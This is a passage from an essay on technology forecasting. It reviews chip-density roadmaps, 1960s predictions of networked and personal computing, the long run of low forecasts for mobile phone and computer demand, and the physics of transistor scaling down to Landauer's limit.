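The steps between generations are smaller still. TSMC (2026) expects its N2U process to raise logic density by 2 to 3 per cent in 2028, and A13 to need 6 per cent less area than A14 in 2029. Another process, A16, has slipped from late 2026 to 2027, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2026 by the Numbers* (2026).

The Belgian research centre imec has targets that extend further ahead, which Tom's Hardware lists in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*. Engineers build logic from standard blocks, and they estimate density from the height of a block multiplied by the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates. A smaller product means higher density. Imec expects the spacing to fall from 48 nanometres now to 42 around 2030 and to stay there until about 2036. It expects the height to fall from 132 nanometres to 50 by 2038, partly because engineers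 will stack transistors on top of each other. These figures give about 3.2 times today's density by 2038, or a doubling roughly every seven years, compared with 64 times if density doubled every two years.

Engineers have predicted the end of transistor shrinking too early. Design & Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024* reported that engineers preparing the international roadmap expected traditional scaling to stop around 2024, because there would be no room for the electrical contacts between gates. Imec now expects gate spacing to stop shrinking around 2030, at least for several years.

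Industry analysts describe the current rate of improvement in opposite ways. TechInsights' *TSMC 2025 Technology Symposium* describes it as remarkable that A14's promised gains essentially match those of N2. Wong, Koch and Chiang (2026), in *Interconnects Beyond Copper, 1,000 CFETs, SK Hynix Next-Gen NAND, 2D Materials*, write that improvements have "slowed to a crawl" despite huge research efforts. Both can be right, because gains can be steady from one generation to the next and still be small.

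The number of transistors that a customer can buy in one package is growing faster than Moore's rule of doubling every two years. TSMC now joins silicon with 5.5 times the largest area that a printing machine can expose at once, and it plans to reach 14 times in 2028, a 2.5-fold increase in about two years. But the extra transistors come from extra silicon, which the customer must pay for, whereas Moore originally argued that each component would become cheaper. He also considered this approach in 1965, when he wrote that it might prove more economical to build large systems out of smaller functions, packaged separately and then connected.

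## Which visions of networked personal computing came true?

Moore predicted home computers and portable communications in 1965, but he did not describe how people would use them. Several other writers did between 1960 and 1972, some in great detail. Few people at the time had ever touched a computer, and a user normally handed a program to an operator and collected a printout later. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) imagined a commander directing a battle this way. The commander would formulate his problem today, see a programmer tomorrow, and next week receive twenty feet of paper covered in numbers.

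### Computing sold like electricity

In 1957 the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of measurements into comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see the answer. He argued that a computer could do the clerical part if it responded at once. But a large computer was too fast and too expensive to serve one person, so many users would have to share it. Engineers were already developing *time-sharing*, in which a computer switches between users so quickly that each seems to have it alone. Licklider expected that in 10 or 15 years "thinking centers" would combine this service with the functions of a library, and that fast lines would connect them to one another.

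Licklider's account of what people needed has held up better than his assumptions about cost. He wrote that storing much of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, unless things changed markedly, billions of dollars. He therefore expected computers to hold citations and data but not whole papers. He was about right for the early 1970s, since the online medical index MEDLINE opened in 1971 with citations only. But the price of storage was already falling fast. McCarthy (1972), a Stanford computer scientist who had spoken at a conference in Bordeaux in 1970, described a laser device whose maker claimed that it stored a trillion bits for $1 million, or about $4 a book. Licklider's figure implies a dollar a bit, and McCarthy's implies a dollar for a million bits. They were probably pricing different kinds of memory, but storing whole books had still become affordable within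 ten years.

In *The Computers of Tomorrow* (1964), Martin Greenberger, who taught management at MIT, expected shared computers to create an industry in which an "information utility" would sell computing from central machines, much as a power company sells electricity. He calculated that three cents, enough to keep a large light bulb burning all night, bought about 30,000 additions. He predicted that, barring unforeseen obstacles, online computing might be as common by 2000 as the telephone was in 1964. He also thought that the industry would be a regulated monopoly or be led by one or two giant firms, because computation cannot be stored, so a supplier needs enough machines for the busiest hour, and because the software would be a huge investment.

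Like Greenberger, the Canadian technologist Douglas Parkhill wrote about the idea, devoting his book *The Challenge of the Computer Utility* (1966) to it. History of Information's *Douglas Parkhill Issues a Predictive Discussion of the Features of Cloud Computing* credits him with exploring features of cloud computing (renting remote computers over the internet) decades before they became common. In the same decade, Time magazine predicted that computers would become "a sort of public utility of information".

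Greenberger's date of 2000 was somewhat early. About four in five American households had a telephone in 1964, but only about four in ten had internet access in 2000, and it took roughly another fifteen years for internet access to reach the telephone's 1964 level. Many of the uses he listed are now routine, including card payments that a central computer checks against the customer's balance, shopping from home and automated share trading. He also expected the utility to earn money both from handling a sale and from selling the data about it. But he was wrong about who would own the computers.

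### Working together through a machine

Licklider and Greenberger mostly described one person consulting a computer, but Douglas Engelbart, an electrical engineer at the Stanford Research Institute, wanted groups to use computers to think together. In an account on the Doug Engelbart Institute's website, he recalls that the idea came to him while he was looking for a useful career. He pictured himself at a large screen, like the radar consoles he had once serviced, with colleagues at other screens attached to the same computer.

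*Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, describes an architect who sits at a screen three feet across, draws a building on its hillside, views it from the road, and learns that glare from one window will dazzle drivers on midsummer mornings. Engelbart gave no date for this and did not rely on cheaper hardware. He argued that nobody needed to wait for bigger, faster or more intelligent computers. In December 1968 he gave a 90-minute demonstration in San Francisco of a working system with a mouse and linked documents, in which he and a colleague on video edited the same text.

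Architects now work much as Engelbart described, and the mouse spread around the world. The keyset, a small one-handed keyboard that he meant people to use alongside it, never became nearly as popular, according to a note in *Douglas Carl Engelbart Developing the Underlying Concepts for Contemporary Computing*. People also didn't adopt anything like the special language, more precise than English, in which his imagined researchers wrote their arguments. His boldest claim was that gains in intellectual effectiveness could match the gains in personal mobility since the days of the horse. An airliner flies nearly twenty times as fast as Stine's rider, and nobody has measured a comparable gain in people's ability to solve problems. Even the Doug Engelbart Institute's *A Field Guide to 'Augmenting Human Intellect'* states that the world has barely begun to achieve the report's potential.

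Engelbart's work persuaded Licklider and Robert Taylor, who ran the computing office of the US Defense Department's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). They attended a project meeting that Engelbart held through a computer, and judged that the group did in two days what would normally have taken a week. Licklider and Taylor (1968) concluded in *The Computer as a Communication Device* that within a few years people would communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face. This was a lot to infer from one meeting, especially one with everyone in the same room.

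In 1968, Licklider and Taylor had firmer grounds for forecasting a network. Small computers called message processors would link large ones of different makes, and many users would share each line by sending short messages in turn. They thought experiments would take at least two years to reach a significant level, and that working systems might reach "critical size" in as little as six years if everyone joined in. ARPA linked its first computers in 1969, so the first estimate was good. By 1974 the network still served mainly researchers, and the general public did not get online until the 1990s.

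Licklider and Taylor were right that people would form communities around common interests instead of common location. They were less accurate about how people would use the network. They expected people to run programs on distant machines and to link files instead of sending letters, but within a few years email made up most of the network's traffic. They also expected purely business trips to become rare, but business travel kept growing until the 2020 pandemic.

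In a February 1945 letter to the magazine Wireless World, the British science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke pointed out that a satellite at the right height circles the Earth in 24 hours and so stays above one spot, and that three of them could cover the planet. He thought this was perhaps half a century away, but the United States had a communications satellite in such an orbit by 1964. That year he predicted on the BBC programme Horizon that people would be able to reach their friends anywhere without knowing where they were, and that within perhaps fifty years a man could run his business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London. Both were possible by 2014. He also thought that cities would lose their purpose as meeting places, but a larger share of humanity lives in cities now than in 1964.

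### Why people bought computers instead of terminals

The utility's customers would have had only a terminal, a keyboard with a screen or printer, connected to a computer elsewhere. Licklider and Taylor worked out what an hour of this would cost one user:

| Item | 1968 estimate | After six years, if only processing and storage got cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Share of a processor | $5.00 | $0.63 |
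| Storage | $2.80 | $0.35 |
| Line to the computer | $3.00 | $3.00 |
| Software support | $1.00 | $1.00 |
| Total | about $16 | about $9 |

Licklider and Taylor observed that the cost of processing and storage had been halving at least every two years for two decades. The second column of figures applies that rate over six years, which cuts costs to an eighth. They hoped that mass production would make terminals cheaper too, but worried more about the communications line because its price was hardly falling.

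They treated the line as an obstacle to the network, but the same figures also count against the utility, since by 1974 a user would be paying $3 an hour to reach 63 cents' worth of processor. If the processor kept halving in cost, it would cost half a cent an hour by 1988. At some point it becomes cheaper to put the processor on the user's desk and use the line only for messages and shared information. Time-sharing existed because processors were scarce, so the falling costs that made it affordable also removed the reason for it. Greenberger noted that the cost of computing was falling steadily while electricity rates had been stable for over twenty years, but he counted this in favour of his comparison.

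Alan Kay, a computer scientist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, concluded from falling prices that individuals could own computers. *A Personal Computer for Children of All Ages* (Kay, 1972) defined a personal computer as one that cost no more than a television and that its user owned and could carry along with other things.

Kay named his imagined personal computer the Dynabook. He advised readers to treat his note as science fiction, but said trends in miniaturization and price almost guaranteed that much of it would happen soon. In his story, two nine-year-olds link their Dynabooks in a park to play a space-battle game, then rewrite the program so that the sun's gravity pulls on the ships. A father reads business files on a plane and tries to copy a racy story from an airport machine without paying.

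A portable computer at Kay's price took much longer to arrive than "the near future" suggests. In 1977 the American retailer Tandy sold a complete home computer with a screen for $600, but it wasn't portable. Apple's first iPad, which matched the Dynabook's size and cost about as much as a television, went on sale in 2010 at $499. The commentary *Notes on the Dynabook* observes that Kay's ideas now look commonplace because they were widely adopted. This is true of the device, but Kay cared most about children learning by writing their own programs, and most children with a tablet never write one.

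In 1970 McCarthy forecast that a terminal suitable for homes, which then cost about $10,000, would cost $500 to $1,000 by 1975. In 1977 that much money bought a whole computer from Tandy. Yet Madnick (1977), in *Trends in computers and computing*, was still writing about the older idea of the information utility.

The computer utility came back in part. In 2006 Amazon began renting out computers by the hour, and Greenberger's point about the busiest hour helps explain why firms wanted them. Customers whose busy hours differ can share machines and need fewer in total. Three companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) now sell most cloud computing, which is close to the small group of giants he expected. However, no government regulates them as it would a power company, and their customers connect with phones and laptops that are powerful computers themselves, not with simple terminals.

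### Where the hits and misses cluster

| | Came true | Failed, or came much later |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Portable computer (Kay); drawing and editing on a screen (Engelbart) | Keyset (Engelbart); speech recognition within about five years (Licklider) |
| Network | Linked computers of different makes (Licklider and Taylor); fixed satellites (Clarke) | Critical size by 1974 (Licklider and Taylor) |
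| Use | Card payment and home shopping (Greenberger); customer reviews (McCarthy) | Linked files in place of letters (Licklider and Taylor) |
| Business model | Sale of customer data (Greenberger) | Regulated utility (Greenberger); the end of intrusive advertising (McCarthy) |
| Social effect | Communities of common interest (Licklider and Taylor) | Fewer business trips (Licklider and Taylor); a stable economy (Greenberger); the decline of cities (Clarke) |

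The successes are mostly devices, networks and everyday uses, and the failures are mostly business models and social effects. Wise found the same pattern in forecasts from 1890 to 1940. Speech recognition is the main exception among the devices. Licklider reported that several organisations would gladly take on building a 2,000-word recogniser in five years. In Kay's 1972 story, the father is still wishing for the "long-promised" feature. Good dictation software for ordinary computers did not go on sale until the 1990s, because the problem needed new methods as well as cheaper parts.

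Several social forecasts went wrong because they did not account for how other people would react. Greenberger thought that electronic payment would put thieves out of work and that computers could monitor their own operation for embezzlement, but criminals moved online. He also hoped that a central record of credit and share trading would bring the United States "within an arm's length" of a stable economy. McCarthy reasoned that advertisers could no longer force themselves on readers who had programs to screen out unwanted material. He expected readers to pay a small price for each item, and authors to converge on considered positions as they revised their work in response to critics. Instead, advertising pays for much of the web, and online arguments seldom end in agreement.

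Licklider and Taylor, Kay, and McCarthy argued from falling prices. They were right that computing would become affordable, but they expected it to reach ordinary people one to four decades earlier than it did. Cheaper processors were not enough, because people also needed cheap screens, batteries and communication lines, and somebody had to write the software. Licklider (in 1960) and Engelbart, by contrast, argued mainly from what people needed. They described the work well but said little about when it would change. Licklider allowed about five years to develop his partnership between people and computers, and about fifteen to use it before machines could think for themselves, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

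### Plans or forecasts?

Predicting something is easier if you are about to build it. Licklider had run ARPA's computing office until 1964, and Taylor was running it when they published their article, which mentioned ARPA's plan for a network of 14 computers. Engelbart built the system he had proposed. In *Personal Dynamic Media*, Kay and Goldberg (1977) described how their group at Xerox was designing and building towards the Dynabook. By this argument, they were all announcing their plans, so their accuracy is weak evidence that people can foresee technology.

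The objection is strong for the early dates, since Taylor could estimate when network experiments would begin because he was paying for them. The objection is weaker for what happened afterwards, because his office could pay for a network of 14 computers but could not make a billion people join one. Xerox could not make people buy its ideas either. In 1981 it launched an office computer based on its research, priced at more than $16,000, and sold few. Other companies made the same ideas popular once the parts were cheap.

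The planners also had money and skill behind projects that did not last. Fano, who wrote *The Computer Utility and the Community* (1967), headed MIT's Project MAC, which had one of the best-known time-sharing systems and was designing a successor as a full computer utility. ARPA also funded Project MAC. At about that time, according to Scientific American's *Information* (1966), 30 people could use one large computer at once. The engineers built what they had planned, but the personal computer displaced it. If capable people were enough to make a forecast come true, the utility should have done as well as the network. It did not because cheaper chips favoured small computers joined by a network over large ones with many terminals.

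### The visions that people forgot

Selection affects this record too, because people have forgotten many less successful versions of the same idea. In the 1960s Ted Nelson, who coined the word "hypertext", began planning a worldwide library called Xanadu, with links that never broke and automatic payments to authors. It never came into general use. In 1979 Britain's Post Office opened Prestel, which sent pages of information to television sets over the telephone, but it never had more than about 90,000 subscribers. The American newspaper group Knight-Ridder closed a similar service, Viewtron, in 1986 after losing some $50 million. Both services sold roughly what McCarthy had promised in his 1976 draft *Home Computer Terminals*, where he wrote that the home terminal would begin to change personal business within five years, and within twenty would change it as much as the car had changed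 travel.

In *Information*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote that computers could adapt teaching to each student, and McCarthy expected cost-effective systems within the 1970s. Computers reached most classrooms much later, and mostly as tools for writing and looking things up. Kay had doubted the idea from the start, thinking that a teaching machine would at best resemble a well-meaning teacher who lacked talent.

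Selection could also explain part of the pattern in the table. If people remember a text because its device looks familiar, the remembered texts will be more accurate about devices than about society. Less famous forecasts offer a partial check. Ware (1967), in *The Computer in Your Future*, written for RAND, foresaw small, powerful, inexpensive and easy-to-use computers, and perhaps a single cable carrying voice, video and data into every home. He also expected computers to accept ordinary language, which took far longer. McCarthy's Bordeaux paper is much less famous than Kay's, and it too is more accurate about machines and services than about advertising and public debate. But neither text is a randomly chosen forecast. McCarthy republished his paper some thirty years later, with footnotes comparing it with the present, and claimed "quite a few prophet points" for it, while people whose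 forecasts failed had less reason to republish them.

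## Why did the industry underestimate mobile phones and computers?

Kay, McCarthy and others who imagined networked computing expected it to reach ordinary people one to four decades before it did. The companies that sold mobile phones, by contrast, underestimated how many people would use them. The best-known example is a forecast from about 1980 that the United States would have 900,000 cellular subscribers in 2000. Time, citing the US Federal Communications Commission, put the actual number at about 109 million, or about 120 times the forecast. RCR Wireless' *25 YEARS* (2008) gives 97 million, or about 108 times the forecast.

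A cellular network divides a city into small areas called cells, each with its own low-powered transmitter, so that cells a few miles apart can use the same radio channels for different calls. The first commercial American system opened in Chicago in October 1983. The country had a million subscribers by 1987, according to Davis's *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, so it passed the forecast for 2000 thirteen years early.

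### Who made the 900,000 forecast?

The most popular story attributes the underestimate of mobile phones to the consultancy McKinsey. WatersTechnology's *Toward Mobility* says McKinsey was working for the telephone company AT&T in 1980 when it projected 900,000 American subscribers and judged the technology not worth pursuing. So What?'s newsletter article *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market* gives the same number for the whole world. Two marketing professors, Sheth and Sisodia, wrote in about 1994 that the forecast came from AT&T's research arm, Bell Labs. WINLAB's *McCaw/AT&T History* says AT&T filed the projection with the FCC, where Craig McCaw, who ran a cable television business in Washington State, found it in 1981.

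The FCC filing is the most credible of these origins, although WINLAB gives neither a docket number nor a quotation. Others could look up a public filing, and McCaw later used AT&T's data to project cash flows for his bankers. Bell Labs or McKinsey could still have produced the number that AT&T filed. But the McKinsey story is usually told without a report's title, author or text, and people who tell it disagree about whether the number covered one country or the world.

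AT&T's own trial in Chicago later led to estimates about five times the 900,000 figure. The trial began in January 1979 and grew to 2,000 customers, and was meant partly to show how demand varied with price and type of phone. In an April 1981 statement, FCC commissioner Joseph R. Fogarty wrote that these tests pointed to substantially greater demand than people had anticipated (Fogarty, 1981). Davis reports that when companies applied for the first licences in 1982, the usual estimate, based on the Chicago trial, was that 2 per cent of the population, or about 4.6 million people, might subscribe.

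### Twenty years of low forecasts

In November 1980 the magazine Electronic Business printed Motorola's projection of 207,399 phones in ten large American markets in 2000. The Time writer who rediscovered it could not tell whether this meant subscribers, total sales or sales in that year alone. The United States had 109 million users in 2000, about 525 times Motorola's figure rather than the "400 times" he reported, but this ratio compares a whole country with ten markets. If those markets had a quarter of the country's users, Motorola's figure was too low by a factor of about 130. On the same assumption, Motorola expected about 830,000 phones nationwide, so its forecast and the forecast of 900,000 may have been based on the same reasoning.

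Early in 1984, when the United States had fewer than 50,000 mobile phone customers, the marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems predicted over 2 million by the end of the century. According to RCR Wireless, this seemed boastful. The prediction implied that subscribers would double about every three years, but they doubled about every 18 months. Forecasts for the next few months were much closer. Davis cites a survey of 27 systems that had 14 per cent more subscribers after six months than their operators had forecast. If that gap kept widening at the same pace, 28 per cent a year, subscribers would number 50 times the forecast after sixteen years.

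The same thing happened abroad. Australia's Telecom expected 200,000 users within a decade of launch, and Corner (2013) recalls that it had 250,000 in less than three years. Kelly (1996), in *Forecasting the mobile communications market*, written for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, compared forecasts that the trade press had published in 1991 and 1992 with the outcome so far:

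| Subject | Forecast | Outcome by 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| European subscribers to GSM, a digital standard, by 1995 | 1.9 million (BIS Strategic Decisions) | Over 7 million by mid-1995 |
| All European cellular subscribers by 2000 | 11.5 million (EMCI), 16 million (ETCO), 20 million (PA Consulting) | Over 19 million by mid-1995 |
| Cellular subscribers worldwide by 2000 | 100 million (Motorola) | Probably over 75 million by the end of 1995 |
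| Yearly growth of the cellular market | 15% (Economic Services) | 48.8% on average, 1991–95 |

Kelly also listed new forecasts for 2000, from Motorola's 200 million subscribers worldwide to Ericsson's 350 million, with his own agency at 260 million. The actual number was over 700 million, more than twice the highest forecast, even though these forecasters knew how badly earlier forecasts had failed. American analysts made the same mistake. In 1993 they joked about the old forecasts while predicting that the market could reach 25 million subscribers by 1997, according to a 1999 article reprinted in Hill (2020), *#TBT*. It had passed 60 million by early 1999.

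One forecast came close to the total number of wireless devices but misjudged which kinds people would buy. The consultancy Arthur D. Little (1992) expected North Americans to have 94 million wireless devices by 2002, only 30 million of them cellular phones. The rest were pagers, phones on a new type of personal network, and cordless phones that worked only near public base stations. By 2000 the United States alone had about 94 million mobile phones, and the cordless service had already failed in Britain.

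### Car phones, high prices and a low ceiling

Before cellular service, a mobile phone was a car phone, and few people could get one. AT&T had offered the service since 1946, but the FCC allowed it so few channels that New Yorkers could wait years for a connection. In 1968 all the telephone companies' mobile services together had less than 2 megahertz of radio spectrum, a third of what one television channel used. Because the shortage of channels limited the number of customers, that number was a poor measure of how many people wanted a phone. Anyone who extrapolated from it was assuming that the shortage would last, but cellular networks ended it.

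AT&T regarded cellular as a better telephone service for moving vehicles, according to IEEE (2025). Motorola built a hand-held phone in 1973, and its engineer Martin Cooper argued that people could take a portable with them when they parked the car (quoted by Motorola Solutions). But seven years later Motorola was still forecasting only 207,399 phones, so thinking of the right device was not enough to foresee demand. The 1980 magazine article expected car phones to make up most of the market. In Fortune, Leinster (1984) described the whole industry as "phones in cars" and expected nearly a million subscribers by 1990.

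High prices made it seem reasonable to expect a small market. Motorola's 1983 hand-held phone weighed two and a half pounds and cost $3,995, according to the Los Angeles Times' *An evolution from talk to text*, and service cost more than $100 a month. The Chicago trial measured how customers responded to price, but nobody in 1979 could offer them a pocket phone for $100. In 1991 AT&T asked over 1,000 people about a very small phone that they could use almost anywhere, and estimated that more than half of American households would be interested. Respondents were told to assume that the service had been widely available for ten years, and those who were interested might not have bought it. Still, the estimate was far above the 2 per cent from the Chicago trial because the product was different.

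Forecasters also had to guess where growth would stop. The number of people using a new technology often follows a logistic, or S-shaped, curve:

N = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

Here N is the number of users at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the initial growth rate, and t₀ is the date when half the eventual users have joined. The growth rate is r × (1 − N/K). While N is small, this is close to r whatever the ceiling is, so forecasters can learn almost nothing about K from early sales. Many early forecasters assumed a ceiling of 1 or 2 per cent of the population.

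A slowdown is the first real evidence of a ceiling, but for mobile phones it was misleading. Sheth and Sisodia report that American growth fell to 32 per cent in 1992 and recovered to 46 per cent in 1993. A forecaster in 1992 who assumed a logistic curve with an initial growth rate of 50 per cent would have concluded that the market had reached about 36 per cent of its ceiling. With about 11 million subscribers at the time, that put the ceiling at about 30 million. Kelly found a similar dip and recovery in virtually every country and blamed it for many failed forecasts. Growth recovered in some countries because they introduced digital networks, and in others because they licensed new competitors or began selling to households.

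### What falling chip costs implied

By 1980 Moore's first forecast was fifteen years old, and Texas Instruments had already sold an electronic watch for less than $10. A forecaster who knew what Motorola would charge for a phone in 1983, and halved that price every two years in line with Moore's revised rule, would have predicted a price of about $125 after ten years. According to Sheth and Sisodia, the price fell from about $4,000 to under $100 in roughly a decade. The prediction would have been close, though networks subsidised some of the cheapest phones and recovered the money through monthly bills.

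After twenty years the same rule gives a price of $4, which is far too low for a whole phone because batteries, cases and keypads do not follow Moore's law. The sensible conclusion was that by 2000 the electronics would be a small part of the cost, and a pocket phone would cost about as much as other small appliances. Everyone who already paid for a telephone would then be a potential buyer. The United States had about 80 million households in 1980, and more than nine in ten had a phone. One mobile phone for each household with a telephone would have meant over 70 million, about two-thirds of the actual number in 2000.

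This argument is weakest on the cost of service. Sheth and Sisodia's figures show the average monthly bill falling from $197 in 1985 to about $70 in 1994, a rate of one halving every six years, and part of that fall came from new customers making fewer calls. Chips could not create more radio spectrum. AT&T estimated that cutting each network's allocation from 64 to 20 megahertz would raise the investment per user, excluding the phone, from about $650 to $1,600.

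The Time writer adds that Motorola could not have known in 1980 that the government would break up AT&T and that competition would increase. But competition did little to lower prices at first. Each region had only two networks, and a congressional audit in 1993 found that in at least two-thirds of the regions they charged almost the same. The price wars came later, when more companies had licences. A forecaster could therefore have predicted from chip costs that tens of millions of Americans would eventually have mobile phones, but it would have been much harder to predict from them whether this would happen by 2000.

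### How AT&T left and came back

WatersTechnology attributes AT&T's departure from the cellular business to the 900,000 forecast. Davis's account, which draws on people who worked on AT&T's system, makes this doubtful. In 1979 AT&T told Congress that it would build 35 systems covering 70 cities within five years of getting permission, and in 1982 its subsidiary won the first licences. The settlement of the government's antitrust case then separated AT&T from its local telephone companies on 1 January 1984. Cellular counted as a local service, so it went to the seven new regional companies. RCR Wireless says AT&T chose to let the licences go because expectations were so modest. AT&T might well have fought harder for a business it expected to have 100 million customers, but the settlement mattered at least as much as any forecast.

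McCaw read the same low forecast and bought licences. They cost about $4.50 per person in the area covered, so licences for the whole country would have cost about $1 billion. At AT&T's $1,600 per user, networks for 900,000 subscribers would have cost another $1.4 billion. If each subscriber had paid the average 1985 bill, revenue would have been about $2.1 billion a year. These figures leave out running costs, but they suggest the licences were cheap even if the forecast was right.

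By 1989 McCaw was paying $350 per resident for control of LIN Broadcasting, which held licences in New York, Los Angeles, Dallas and Houston. If only 2 per cent of residents had subscribed, that price would have been $17,500 per subscriber, or more than seven years of bills at the 1985 rate. The bidders must have expected far more subscribers than that, while the trade press was still publishing low forecasts. AT&T bought a third of McCaw's company for $3.8 billion in 1992 and agreed the following year to a full merger worth $11.5 billion.

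### Low forecasts for computers

Early estimates of the demand for computers also started from existing uses. Vivian Bowden, who was trying to sell computers around 1951, later recalled that the British mathematician Douglas Hartree thought three machines, at Cambridge, Manchester and Teddington, could do all the calculations the country would ever need. If Bowden remembered correctly, Hartree was counting the calculations that people already did by hand. In Hoff's story, Intel's marketing staff counted existing minicomputers in the same way. IBM launched its first personal computer in 1981 and expected to sell about 240,000 in five years, but it passed that number in about two.

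The most famous low forecast is probably not genuine. Thomas Watson, the head of IBM, supposedly said in 1943 that there was a world market for maybe five computers, but nobody has found a record from the time. The most likely origin is a 1953 speech to IBM's shareholders by his son, Thomas Watson Jr. He told them that salesmen had taken the plans for a new computer, the 701, to about twenty organisations, hoping for five orders, and had come back with eighteen. IBM's actual forecast was therefore too low by a factor of more than three, but it covered only one expensive model and one sales trip.

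Ken Olsen, who co-founded the minicomputer maker Digital Equipment Corporation, apparently said in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer in his home. The quotation usually appears without its context, and even *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* cites him simply as a doubter of home computers. Olsen later explained that he had meant a central computer that would control a home's lights, doors and meals, and few homes are run that way. His company's record is better evidence that he misjudged the market, since it did not sell personal computers until 1982 and few people bought them.

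## Why could chips gain from shrinking when aircraft could not gain from speed?

Cheap phones and computers depended on engineers fitting more transistors onto each chip, which from the mid-1970s they did mostly by making the transistors smaller. A smaller transistor costs less, switches faster and uses less energy. An aeroplane normally needs more power to fly faster, and far more near the speed of sound. This difference is the most obvious physical explanation for why bold extrapolations worked for chips and failed for aircraft.

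### What happens when a transistor shrinks

In a transistor, a voltage on a terminal called the gate draws electric charge into a channel in the silicon beneath it, which lets current flow along the channel. A thin layer of insulating oxide separates the gate from the channel.

In 1970 IBM formed a small group to take advantage of expected advances in printing finer circuits, as its member Robert Dennard (1981) recalled. Engineers had already considered shrinking transistors in proportion, and the Computer History Museum's *1974* lists a 1962 report on the subject. The IBM group worked out the consequences in detail and tested them. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET’s with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) divided a transistor's length, width, oxide thickness and voltage by the same factor, k. They also made the concentration of impurity atoms in the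 silicon k times higher so that the gate could still control the shorter channel.

The electric field in the transistor is the voltage divided by the distance over which it acts. Both fall by k, so the field stays the same and the charges move at the same speed over a shorter distance. The other changes follow from standard formulas:

| Quantity | Depends on | Change | With k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
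| Area | length × width | 1/k² | about half |
| Current, I | (width ÷ length) × voltage² ÷ oxide thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Capacitance, C (charge stored per volt) | length × width ÷ oxide thickness | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Delay | C × voltage ÷ I | 1/k | 0.71, or 1.4 times the speed |
| Power per transistor | voltage × I | 1/k² | about half |
| Power per unit of area | power ÷ area | 1 | unchanged |
| Energy per switch | power × delay | 1/k³ | 0.36 |

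With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds about twice as many transistors, each 1.4 times as fast, and gives off no more heat than before. Ten such steps would put more than 800 times as many transistors in the same area, each about 29 times as fast, so the chip could do about 24,000 times as much switching with the same cooling.

The IBM group checked the rule by building transistors with oxide layers 100 and 20 nanometres thick, so k was 5. When they plotted the smaller transistor's voltage and current on scales five times finer, its curves nearly matched those of the larger one. They thought the exact match in current was partly luck, because they could not measure the channel length precisely. In larger test devices, charge moved about 10 per cent less freely through the silicon with more impurities.

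Dennard and colleagues also identified two things that do not improve with shrinking. The first is how sharply a transistor turns off. Below its switching voltage, the current falls tenfold with each fixed drop in voltage, and the size of that drop depends on temperature, not on the size of the transistor. If engineers keep lowering the operating voltage, transistors that are switched off eventually leak. The second is the delay in wires. A wire shrunk by a factor of k in every dimension has k times the resistance, so signals take as long as before to travel along it, while the transistors at either end get faster.

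Dennard scaling depended on lowering the voltage as transistors shrank. In his lecture slides, *Introduction to CMOS VLSI Design*, Kogge (2018) considers shrinking everything by a factor of k except the voltage. The circuit could then run k² times as fast, but heat per unit of area would rise by a factor of k³, or 2.7 times when k is 1.4. Chipmakers did something in between. Kogge estimates that before 2004 they cut the voltage by a factor of only about k^0.7 at each step, so heat per unit of area rose by roughly a fifth per step, though the energy for each switching cycle still fell by more than half. The voltage then almost stopped falling, which ended Dennard scaling.

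Moore anticipated this rule in 1965 when he remarked that smaller circuits could run faster on the same power per unit of area, though he gave no derivation and did not mention lowering the voltage. He accepted that an ordinary computer of the time would glow brightly if squeezed into the volume of its components. But most of the power goes into charging wires and other parts that store charge, and a circuit in a small area has little to charge.

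### How far chips were from any physical limit

Dennard's rule gives the gain from each step of shrinking, but not the number of steps possible. That number depends on how small a switch can be and how little energy it can use. No law of physics sets a minimum weight for a bit, and anything that can reliably be in one of two states can represent it.

The physicist Richard Feynman made this argument in a December 1959 talk, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960). He allowed about 100 atoms for each bit, so that stray movements of atoms would not destroy it. He estimated that all the books in the world held about 10¹⁵ bits, which at that density would fit in a cube one two-hundredth of an inch wide. As evidence that such density was possible, he noted that DNA uses about 50 atoms per bit.

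He applied the same reasoning to computers. He thought that a machine able to recognise a face would need vastly more elements than the computers of 1959. Built from parts of the time, it might be the size of the Pentagon and need the output of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a large American power producer. It would also be slow, because no signal can cross a building faster than light, so faster computers would have to be smaller. He suggested wires 10 to 100 atoms across and saw no physical law against them, though he admitted that he did not know a practical way to make them.

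Energy does have a floor. To erase a bit, a device that could be in either of two states has to end up in one particular state, whatever it held before. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM argued that this must release heat of at least

E = k_B × T × ln 2,

where k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy, and T is the temperature above absolute zero. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026) points out that the limit strictly applies to idealised, slow operation, so a useful computer will always use more. But the limit applies only to operations that discard information. A circuit that could run each step backwards could in principle use less, although nobody sells one for general computing.

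The commercial transistor that Dennard and colleagues took as their starting point had a channel 5 micrometres long, an oxide 100 nanometres thick, and a supply of 12 to 15 volts. If it was as wide as it was long, charging and discharging its gate used roughly 1.5 × 10⁻¹² joules. This leaves out the wires, so the real figure was higher. The table compares it with later figures:

| | Energy in joules | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
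|---|---|---|
| Typical transistor, early 1970s (gate only) | 1.5 × 10⁻¹² | about 500 million |
| The same transistor, shrunk five times by the 1974 rule | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ | about 4 million |
| Typical logic gate in 2026 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ | about 100,000 |
| Lowest practical switch, estimated in 2023 | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10 to 350 |
| Landauer's limit at room temperature | 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 |

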